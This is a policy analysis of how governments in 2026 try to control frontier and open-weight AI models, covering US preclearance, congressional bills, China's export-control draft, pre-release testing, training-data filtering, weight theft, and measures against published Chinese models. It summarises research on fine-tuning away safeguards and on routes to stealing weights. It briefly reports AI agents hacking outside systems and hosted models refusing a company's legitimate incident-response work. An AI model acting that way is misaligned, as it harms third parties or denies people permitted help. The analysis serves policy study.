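President Trump's executive order of June 2 invited developers to let the government examine new models before release. It allows 30 days for this, down from 90 in an earlier version. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that this period comes before a developer shares a model with its trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after the order, Anthropic received Lutnick's letter.

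OpenAI was next, releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It said publicly that the government had requested this. The administration approved a general release on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The article argues that developers now need permission in practice, whatever the executive order says.

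The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, and R Street, which generally opposes regulation, both described the June letter as the preclearance regime that the executive order had ruled out. OpenAI never had to test whether it could refuse, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that had refused.

A system like this can be very effective against a few large American companies, but it is also unpredictable. Officials finished the framework in early August without publishing it. It was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear even which models the framework covered. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, warns there that a president could use such a system to reward friends and punish critics. A developer can't easily prove unfair treatment under rules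 that nobody outside the process may read.

### What Congress has considered

Public alarm rose sharply in early September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, reports that AI stocks fell worldwide after the heads of some of the largest companies called for slower development. AI agents had also reportedly hacked outside systems.

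Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a response. Their draft would have created a "duty of care" requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm, and the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that they had done so. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Companies would have gained a single national rule but also faced a regulator that could block their products.

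By mid-September the negotiators had not published any text, and they disagreed about who would run the safety tests, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. On September 16 a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote to Senate leaders asking for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws (ARI, 2026). The talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

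After the November elections, members of Congress proposed stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the bills would override stronger state laws. None had become law as of December 4, so six months after the shutdown the United States still had no statute that clearly allowed such a shutdown.

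### Limits that developers set together

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI companies agree to limit how far their models may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would raise the limits only after showing that their safeguards were good enough for the next level.

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

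perplexity = 1 ÷ (typical probability the model gave to each correct token)

A model has a perplexity of 8 if it gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight on average, using the geometric mean. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is easy to calculate and, unlike a FLOP count, measures what a model has learned, so a limit based on it would not weaken as training became cheaper.

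Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to cooperate but doubted the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on perplexity would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or programming without improving its prediction of ordinary text. An agreement would bind only the companies that joined, and rivals that agree to hold back their products may need protection from competition law.

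### When the developer is abroad

A hosted model is under the control of the country where its developer and servers are. So in June, an American official could take Fable away from a user in Brazil, whose own government had no say. For the same reason, the American government cannot take away a model that Moonshot runs in China. It can threaten Moonshot's supply of chips or its American customers, but Moonshot could keep serving everyone else.

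China's government has that power and rules for using it. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that developers must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a model to the public there. More than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025, and the agency can fine or suspend a provider. This record shows that officials can review hundreds of hosted models before release without stopping the industry's growth. However, the reviews include political censorship, so they don't show that Beijing would stop a model for the reasons that worried Washington.

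The European Union regulates access to its market. The AI Act covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and most foreign developers must appoint a representative there. This gives the Commission influence over OpenAI and Google, which have large European businesses, but much less over a company with no European staff, property or paying customers.

A government can still try to block a foreign service, as courts have done with pirate sites. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its best model, so Italians could keep using the model on another company's servers.

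## Can a government stop weights from being published?

Italy acted against DeepSeek only after the weights were public. To stop publication, a government has to act between training and release, when an order to the developer is enough because it still holds every copy. But neither the United States nor China, where most frontier developers are based, forbids publication. The American rule on model weights, issued in January 2025, exempted published weights, and officials never enforced it. China's draft of October 2026 covers publication but would grant licenses for it automatically.

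### The American rule on closed weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A company would have needed a license to send such weights to most of the world, with exceptions for many companies from the United States and 18 close allies. Customers could still have used the models as a service, because that would not have moved the weights.

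Published weights were exempt, whatever the size of the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. American export rules also generally don't cover freely available information, and a ban on publishing would have raised free speech concerns. The bureau also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since there was little point in restricting them.

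An American developer would therefore have needed a license to send its weights privately to one company in India, but not to post them for the whole world. That is backwards for a rule meant to keep a dangerous ability away from everyone. It makes more sense if officials mainly wanted to keep rival states from acquiring the best American models, and assumed that a company would not give away a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

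On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The loudest objections had been to the limits on chips, not to the control on weights. Classification 4E091 stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule on rented chips removed it. No developer ever had to apply for a license under it, so it provides no evidence of how well such a control would work.

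### China's draft of October 2026

China keeps a list of technologies whose export it controls. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, one part of the list bans exports and a much longer part restricts them. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list, 23 of them in AI (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, Announcement 48 of 2026). The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

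The thresholds are in an annex. According to Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for a Chinese magazine, the core technology of a large model becomes restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

The compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is the same as in the abandoned American rule and California's law, but the parameter limit will probably cover more Chinese models. Kimi K3 is well over the parameter limit, but because it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, more than five times as many as in the example training run. Rong also lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as above 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion,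 is below the limit but in the top ten.

A developer can avoid the parameter limit by building a slightly smaller model. The ranking is harder to avoid, and it solves a problem with fixed thresholds because it always covers ten models, however cheap training becomes. But which models it covers depends on whose ranking officials use, and a model can be in the top ten without being dangerous.

The ministries also propose to ban some exports completely. These include models trained on "core data", China's legal category for the data most important to national security, and technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code. AI technology that helps people find software vulnerabilities would be restricted but not banned. It is unclear which rule would apply to a general model that can do both. If officials decided that a model's ability to write malware put it in the banned category,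 they could use the list to stop its developer from publishing it.

The treatment of a restricted model depends on how it leaves China. The table follows the commerce ministry's explanation, as reported by Xie and Huang (谢 and 黄, 2026) of the news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

| What the developer does with a restricted model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers it abroad through an app, website or programming interface | Not an export |
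| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not an export |
| Runs it on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Export, with an automatic license if the risk is fairly controllable |
| Publishes it as open source | Export, with an automatic license |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs an ordinary license |

The controls do not cover technology that is already public through an open-source release or an academic paper. This exemption does not apply to a model's first release, because until then the weights are not public. The developer would therefore need an automatic license once, to publish the weights, and the state would have no further control after that. The ministry says such exports could go ahead essentially as soon as the company reports them.

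Like the American rule, the draft is stricter about giving a model to one foreign customer than about giving it to everyone. But it would also require Chinese developers to tell the government before they published a top model, which the American rule did not. Officials who later wanted to stop a release could make the license less automatic without creating a new system.

A temporary version took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the revised list is in force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must name the recipient, country, purpose and expected value, and the requirement also covers exports already under way. These questions suit a sale better than a public release, which has no particular recipient and no price.

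Registration does not seem to have delayed anyone much. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed open-source releases within a week, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天, 2026), a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The account was defending the policy, so it had reason to choose two easy cases. But Moonshot also published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was the best open-weight model in the world a month later, on November 4, in the middle of the consultation.

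The consultation closed on November 15. The registration requirement has no fixed end date and lasts until the final list takes effect. The ministries intend to keep changing the list as technology develops and to remove entries that are no longer advanced, according to the ministry's answers in *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

### Why Beijing promotes open weights and fears them

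The draft is much milder than some earlier ideas. Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access since June. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the options ranged from registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The companies in the talks included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks also covered unreleased models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story.

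Beijing has good commercial reasons not to go that far. Chinese models have gained customers abroad because they are cheap and increasingly capable, and many of those customers run the models on servers outside China. Open weights probably also ease Chinese developers' shortage of chips, since an American or European host that runs Kimi K3 supplies its own hardware. Yuyuan Tantian adds the political reason that China wants other countries to adopt its approach to regulating technology. China contrasts its own technical thresholds with American rules that sort countries into friends and rivals.

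Another argument in the account is that open weights make AI safer. Training a top model can take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangerous abilities takes far fewer, so publication lets researchers and governments everywhere check a model for themselves. This is true, but an attacker can use the model with the same hardware. Testers who found a serious problem after publication could only warn people about it.

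The main fear is cyberattacks. AsiaOne reports that the abilities of models like Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. A ministry spokesperson told Xie and Huang that AI that writes malicious code could be used against China's infrastructure, military and government systems if "non-state actors" obtained it. An attacker can use an open-weight model from Hangzhou against a Chinese power company as easily as against an American one.

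Officials also worry about losing valuable companies. Manus, which made a popular AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2–2.5 billion. Rong thinks this case strongly influenced the new controls, and the registration rules on ownership are consistent with this. Concern about foreign takeovers, which is separate from concern about dangerous files, may explain why the draft is strictest about private deals.

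### Testing a model before release

A developer can decide not to publish a model, or to change it first, without a government order. To make that decision, it needs to know what harm the most dangerous users could do with the model. An ordinary safety test does not show this, because it measures the model with its safeguards on, and once the weights are published, people can remove safeguards that were added after training.

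OpenAI ran a more realistic test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers acted as attackers. They trained the model further, rewarding it for success at hacking exercises and at tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web for the biology tasks. The retrained model was slightly better at biology than other open-weight models but still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. OpenAI went ahead and published gpt-oss.

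This method is sensible, but the comparison with other open-weight models is a weak safeguard. If every developer may publish a model that is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, these small increases can add up to a large one. The test also reflects what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2025. Attackers can use better training methods and tools later, when the developer can no longer reverse the decision to publish.

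Outsiders can also test a model if the developer gives them time, but the British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3 before its release had no power to block the release. Staged access lets a developer find problems while it can still fix them, and lets defenders use a model before attackers can run it without safeguards. Z.ai delayed publication of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for 11 days before publishing it, though 11 days is very little time for either purpose.

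### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch. The researchers used a list of terms to find documents that might help with biological weapons, then had a small classifier check those documents. Models trained on the filtered data knew much less about biological threats than models trained on the full data, and did just as well on unrelated tests.

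O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That is more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after training could withstand.

That is a big improvement, but an attacker could overcome it with little computing. By the same formula as before, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about nine hours on a single H100 chip. Collecting that much relevant text would be harder. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker who already had the right papers, or connected the model to a search tool, could get around part of the protection.

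In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered training data more precisely, removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but even their largest models were far smaller than Kimi K3.

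Filtering training data works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers about dangerous viruses without making a model worse at writing software. But a model that is good enough at code to fix a vulnerability is also good enough to find one, so a developer could hardly remove that ability and still sell a programming assistant. Most of the official alarm in 2026 was about hacking, so a law that required filtering would not address governments' main concern. Inspectors would also have trouble checking compliance, because developers keep their training data secret.

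### Leaks and theft

Weights can also become public against the developer's wishes. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone on the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the files. Meta had some copies taken down but could not stop people from sharing the rest. Within days, hobbyists were running the smallest model on laptops. That July, Meta let almost anyone download the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2.

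Something similar happened to Mistral in January 2024, when an employee of a customer with early access leaked a compressed version of one of its models. Neither leak required hacking, because the developer had given the files to outsiders and one of them passed them on. Staged access is therefore much safer when outsiders use the model on the developer's servers than when they get their own copy.

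Theft from the developer's own systems is harder, though the thieves may be more capable. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the data center. One useful defense is to limit outgoing traffic, because the files are so large. Copying Kimi K3's weights at one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours. At 10 megabits per second it would take two weeks, and someone might notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025.

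A foreign intelligence service that stole a frontier model would probably keep it secret, because publishing it would give the same model to everyone else. An angry employee or an activist might publish it. They are the greater concern for a government that wants to keep a model from the public, and a ban on publication would give them more reason to steal and release one. The ban would also have to last, and Meta's restriction on LLaMA lasted about a week.

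### One permissive country

A national ban on publication also faces the holdout problem. The best open-weight models in December 2026 were Chinese, so an American ban would have removed only the second-best. A Chinese ban would have mattered more, since by Raschka's figures it would have roughly doubled the lag.

If the United States and China both banned publication, the rest of the world would still have about 18% of the computing capacity added since 2022, more than enough for the 10,000 chips in the example training run. Mistral, in France, already publishes weights. The European Union could restrict a European model, and its law requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which may be before they finish training it. Other countries with large data centers have no such rule. A ban by the United States and China would therefore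 delay the spread of a frontier ability, perhaps by a long time, but any other country that later trained a comparable model could release it to everyone.

In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. A shared limit on publishing weights would be a much bigger step, because each government would have to trust the other not to exempt a model that was winning customers.

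Developers could also move to a permissive country, although this doesn't always work. China's government prohibited Manus's sale to Meta in April 2026, almost a year after the company had left for Singapore, and Manus gave up the deal in August. The government could take eight months because a sale can be undone, but it could not have undone the release if Manus had published weights from Singapore.

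## What can be done once weights are public?

After Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, no government could keep the model private. A government could still give orders to the companies that store the files, run the model for customers or build products on it. American officials discussed such orders over the following months but had issued almost none by early December. The strictest federal rule in force, then a year old, covered only the Pentagon and its contractors, and the developer it named was DeepSeek rather than Moonshot.

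### Eleven days in July

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and said it would release the weights on July 27. Between those dates, only Moonshot or the Chinese government could have stopped the release.

On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration wanted to revive plans from 2025 against Chinese models. Officials had considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, warning American companies against using their models, and making any company that hosted them liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared that regulation would hold back innovation blocked all of these plans, but some of them had since left. One source now expected the government to rely on purchasing rules, threats of Entity List designations and public pressure on companies. A few days later, Treasury Secretary Scott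 Bessent wrote that sanctions were "on the table", as Uren recounts.

The technology industry answered on July 24 with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported a total of 77 signatories. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter does not mention China or Kimi K3.

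Moonshot released the weights on schedule, along with tools for running the model efficiently. Developers anywhere could then copy, change and redistribute it, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). In early August the White House completed its secret framework for testing new models. It explicitly says that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026).

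| Measure | Who must obey | Federal status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on downloads | Everyone in the United States | Proposed in a 2025 Senate bill |
| Liability for hosts | Companies that run the model for others | Considered and dropped in 2025, discussed again in July 2026 |
| Removal from repositories | Hugging Face and similar sites | Not among the plans reported in July |
| Sanctions on the developer | Companies that supply or do business with Moonshot | Threatened in July |
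| Security warnings | Nobody | Three agencies issued an advisory in September |
| Disclosure | Companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in November |
| Purchasing rules | Government agencies and their suppliers | In force at the Pentagon, with wider bills pending |

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, pointed out during the dispute that a government can keep companies from hosting or using a model even if it can't keep individuals from downloading it. Most of the measures in the table depend on that difference.

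### Banning downloads

Republican Senator Josh Hawley proposed the broadest ban in January 2025, after DeepSeek's success had alarmed investors and officials. His bill would prohibit imports of AI technology from China, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*. TechInformed (2025) reported that this would make it illegal to download a model such as DeepSeek R1. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and companies a fine of $100 million.

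Such a law would be hard to enforce against individuals for the same reason as the laws against gun files. Kimi K3's weights fit on one portable drive, and police would rarely know whose drive to search. People could use a VPN or a foreign download site. An import ban might not cover copies downloaded before the law passed, so Congress would have to ban possession or use too.

Bans on foreign software can work when the software depends on its maker. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned American sales of antivirus programs from the Russian company Kaspersky and then cut off their updates. An antivirus program quickly becomes useless without updates. Kimi K3 would keep working without them, although its users would gradually fall behind people with newer models.

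A large company would obey Hawley's bill because its lawyers would not risk $100 million to save money on AI. The ban would therefore mainly affect businesses. In a statement Anthropic published on July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a ban on use by American businesses would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

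A recent case supports him. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. An American ban on business use would not have affected that attacker.

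### Liability for companies that run the model

Few people own the hardware to run Kimi K3, so most use a copy on someone else's machines. That makes hosts a better target for restrictions than downloaders. Under the order that the White House considered in 2025, American companies could have hosted Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

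No host could honestly guarantee that, because testers can find some flaws in a model but can't rule out hidden behavior in 2.8 trillion weights. Amazon or Microsoft would probably drop a cheap Chinese model rather than accept unlimited liability, so for large hosts the order would have worked much like a ban. A small host with few assets might take the risk, since it would have little to lose in a lawsuit.

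Customers could also get around the rule by using a host in another country, or by renting an empty server and loading the weights themselves. Companies that rent out servers usually don't know what their customers run on them. To close that gap, the government would have to make these companies inspect their customers' work, which would be unpopular with businesses that keep private data in the cloud.

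Making American hosts liable could worsen some security problems. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. It told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). If those providers stopped offering Qwen, some of their customers might turn to servers in China, where the developer could see their data. A government that imposed liability on American hosts would therefore need to restrict the Chinese services too.

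Officials would also need a legal basis. An executive order can direct agencies to use powers they already have, but it can't create a new right to sue. The copyright ruling in *Cox* suggests that judges will be slow to hold a host liable for what its customers do without clear instructions from Congress. In 2025 the Commerce Department drafted different rules under its power to protect technology supply chains, which might have given officials a firmer basis, but those rules were dropped along with the order.

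### Taking the files down

An order could force Hugging Face, an American company, to remove Kimi K3 from its site, the best-known place to download the model. Far fewer people can store and share Kimi K3 than could share music on Napster, because at 1.56 terabytes it takes up as much space as about 300,000 songs. It would stay available on BitTorrent only as long as enough people kept their copies online.

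However, Alibaba runs its own repository, ModelScope, in China, and an American order would not reach it. Removal also gets harder with time. A site can recognize an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. Users of open-weight models routinely publish compressed and fine-tuned versions under new names. Moderators would have to decide which of these versions still counted as Kimi K3, and some are useful products unrelated to the danger that worried officials.

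The British experience with pirate sites suggests that removing a model would work best if many repositories did it at once. They would also have to act soon after publication, before people had made many altered copies. Kimi K3 had been public for more than four months by early December, so removing it then would have had much less effect than in July. A later removal could still make the model harder to find for people with little skill or patience.

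### Sanctioning Moonshot

The Entity List restricts what companies may send to a listed organization, but using a file that the organization has already published is not an export to it. Listing Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai and the GLM models, therefore did little to restrict its published weights. The United States added Zhipu to the list in January 2025, accusing it of helping to modernize China's military. Zhipu still released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal testers called Zhipu's latest model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far.

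That doesn't prove the listing was useless, because Zhipu might have built even better models with unrestricted access to American chips. But the listing didn't stop the company from publishing its models or Americans from using them. The government added seven more companies to the list on November 25, including the Singapore company Megaspeed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the government cited the risk that these companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users, and didn't mention models.

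Financial sanctions from the Treasury Department would go further, because they can forbid Americans to do any business with a company. They would end sales of Moonshot's own hosted service to American customers. Large American hosts might also have to drop the model or break its license, which requires them to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot that sanctions would forbid. Moonshot could waive that requirement. The 1977 law behind most American sanctions also exempts "informational materials", and a company that wanted to keep using the weights could argue that they qualify.

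Officials justified sanctions by citing distillation rather than danger to the public. By April, Representative Bill Huizenga had drafted a bill to identify companies in China and Russia that improperly copy American models and to consider sanctioning them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation against Moonshot and said developers in both countries commonly use distillation, according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

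Sanctions for distillation could deter future campaigns, but they can't remove what Kimi K3 has already learned. They also might not weaken later models much. Uren quotes Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, doubting that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. Ball's doubts are somewhat more credible because OpenAI would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

Anthropic has tried to stop distillation. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), it reported in October that new defenses had reduced by 90–99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders could extract, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic measured the reduction on its own systems, and it acknowledged that distillers could move to American services with weaker defenses.

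### Warnings and disclosure

On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese AI companies of "systematic" distillation of American models (CyberScoop). An advisory like this doesn't require anyone to stop using Kimi K3, but it can influence a bank or hospital that would have to explain to its board why it ignored the warning. However, the agencies mainly complained that Chinese developers had copied American products, and a customer who wants a cheap model might not care about that.

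In November, officials discussed a plan to make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Reuters described it as a way to "name and shame" companies without imposing new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support within the administration.

Disclosure works only if companies know what they are using. The coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, so a business could use Composer without realizing it was based on a Chinese model. The same story reports that the delivery company DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi, and that the US government had used an Alibaba model on a website where people search proposed federal regulations.

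The chairmen of the two House committees that wrote the joint report want the government to find out which Chinese models are in use before companies come to depend on them. They compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because replacing a model doesn't require removing equipment from cell towers, and software that can send requests to several models may need only small changes. But a company that has fine-tuned a model and built its tests around it could face months of work, as the chairmen warn.

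Congress has an easier way to influence some of these companies, because many of them want to sell to the government.

### Rules for government buyers

The defense act that Congress passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to exclude DeepSeek's models and remove any it already has. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), section 1532 also covers AI from companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and forbids contractors to use any of these systems. The law firm Freshfields says the contractor ban applies to AI used to perform a defense contract. It extends to "successor" models and to AI that DeepSeek's parent company, the investment firm High Flyer, has supported or indirectly owns 20% of. The defense secretary can grant waivers case by case, including for scientific research.

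Two proposals would go further. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced one of them, the China FIREWALL Act, on October 1. It would apply to the whole federal government. Zhou explains that agencies would have to remove Chinese models and could not buy software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write the rules.

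Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to ban models from ten named companies, including Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and any "derivative" of those models. By mid-October the full House had passed its own defense bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

Purchasing rules are easier to enforce than a general ban because the government chooses its suppliers and can demand paperwork. A supplier that lies about its product risks losing its contracts and being prosecuted. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that such rules could cover companies that serve the government, but that banning China's open models altogether is impossible (Slashdot).

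A supplier can comply by using an American model for government work and Kimi K3 for other work. Some companies may find it simpler to drop Chinese models entirely, which would extend the rule's effect to their private customers. That could be the main commercial effect of the Senate clause, depending on how strictly the Pentagon checked its suppliers.

### Proving where a model came from

The Senate clause covers models that are "substantially derived" from a banned one, and it lists four methods. Each leaves different evidence.

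Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so an inspector who has both the original and fine-tuned weights can find a similarity that two separately trained models would not have. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, rounds the numbers but keeps most of the pattern. Merging combines the weights of several models, which makes each model's contribution harder to see. A supplier can also rearrange a model's internal units, which changes the order of the weights but not the model's answers. A simple comparison of the files would then miss the similarity, though specialists can often undo the rearrangement.

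Distillation is much harder to prove, because the new model has its own weights and has learned only from the old one's answers. An inspector might notice that the two models make the same unusual mistakes, but that doesn't show which one learned from the other. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, the two models would resemble each other even though Anthropic had taken nothing from Moonshot. Both models could also have picked up the mistakes from the same public text, some of which other AI models wrote.

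All but the last of these comparisons require the supplier's weights, which a company selling a hosted service may refuse to provide. The Pentagon could make access a condition of the contract or ask the supplier to keep records of how it trained the model. Either would work reasonably well for an honest company that knows its model's history, but a small contractor that buys its AI from another company, which bought it from a third, may not know that history.

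The word "substantially" will also cause arguments. A programmer might use Kimi K3 to write 1,000 examples for training an American model that had already learned from trillions of tokens. Those examples could strongly affect one skill and barely change the rest. A strict reading would ban models with only a trace of Chinese data, but companies could use a loose one to hide a model's origin through distillation.

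### What defenders would lose

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best-known example of a defender who needed an open model. After hosted models refused to help, the company used its own copy of GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the timeline, identify the passwords and other credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. None of the sensitive data left Hugging Face.

Hawley's bill would have criminalized the download that Hugging Face relied on. Host liability would not have affected that download, because the company ran the model for itself. The developer was on the Entity List, but that did not hinder the download either. The case is therefore good evidence against a ban on downloads or use, but much weaker evidence against the other measures.

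Hugging Face also earns its money from open models and signed the July letter, but that doesn't change what its hosted models refused to do. It might have managed with an American open model, perhaps more slowly. By October, American developers offered more open models. Reflection AI, a startup backed by Nvidia, had released Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Kimi K3.

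Closed developers could also solve much of the problem by giving trusted defenders versions of their models with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But they would have to check defenders in advance, because a company that has just discovered an intruder can't wait weeks for approval. Small organizations would probably be the last to apply. The July letter's signatories argue more generally that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

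### Safety or protectionism?

The signatories argue that open models lower costs, keep customers from depending on one supplier and let outside researchers find flaws. They concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that AI should not be concentrated in a few closed companies, whose failures outsiders might not notice. Many signatories would also profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips for running them, and Microsoft rents out servers.

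Google and OpenAI signed, and Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. He rejected the signatories' claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a model might help someone quickly make a dangerous virus from common materials, while vaccines and other defenses would take years to deliver.

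Amodei asked for three measures instead of a ban: keeping powerful chips out of China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, could be exempt.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote on July 19 that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He calls this regulatory capture, meaning that large companies use fear of AI to obtain rules that only they can easily meet (Fortune (2026)). A source told Axios that every three to five months, leading developers or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. The source did not name the companies, so the claim doesn't contradict Amodei's denial.

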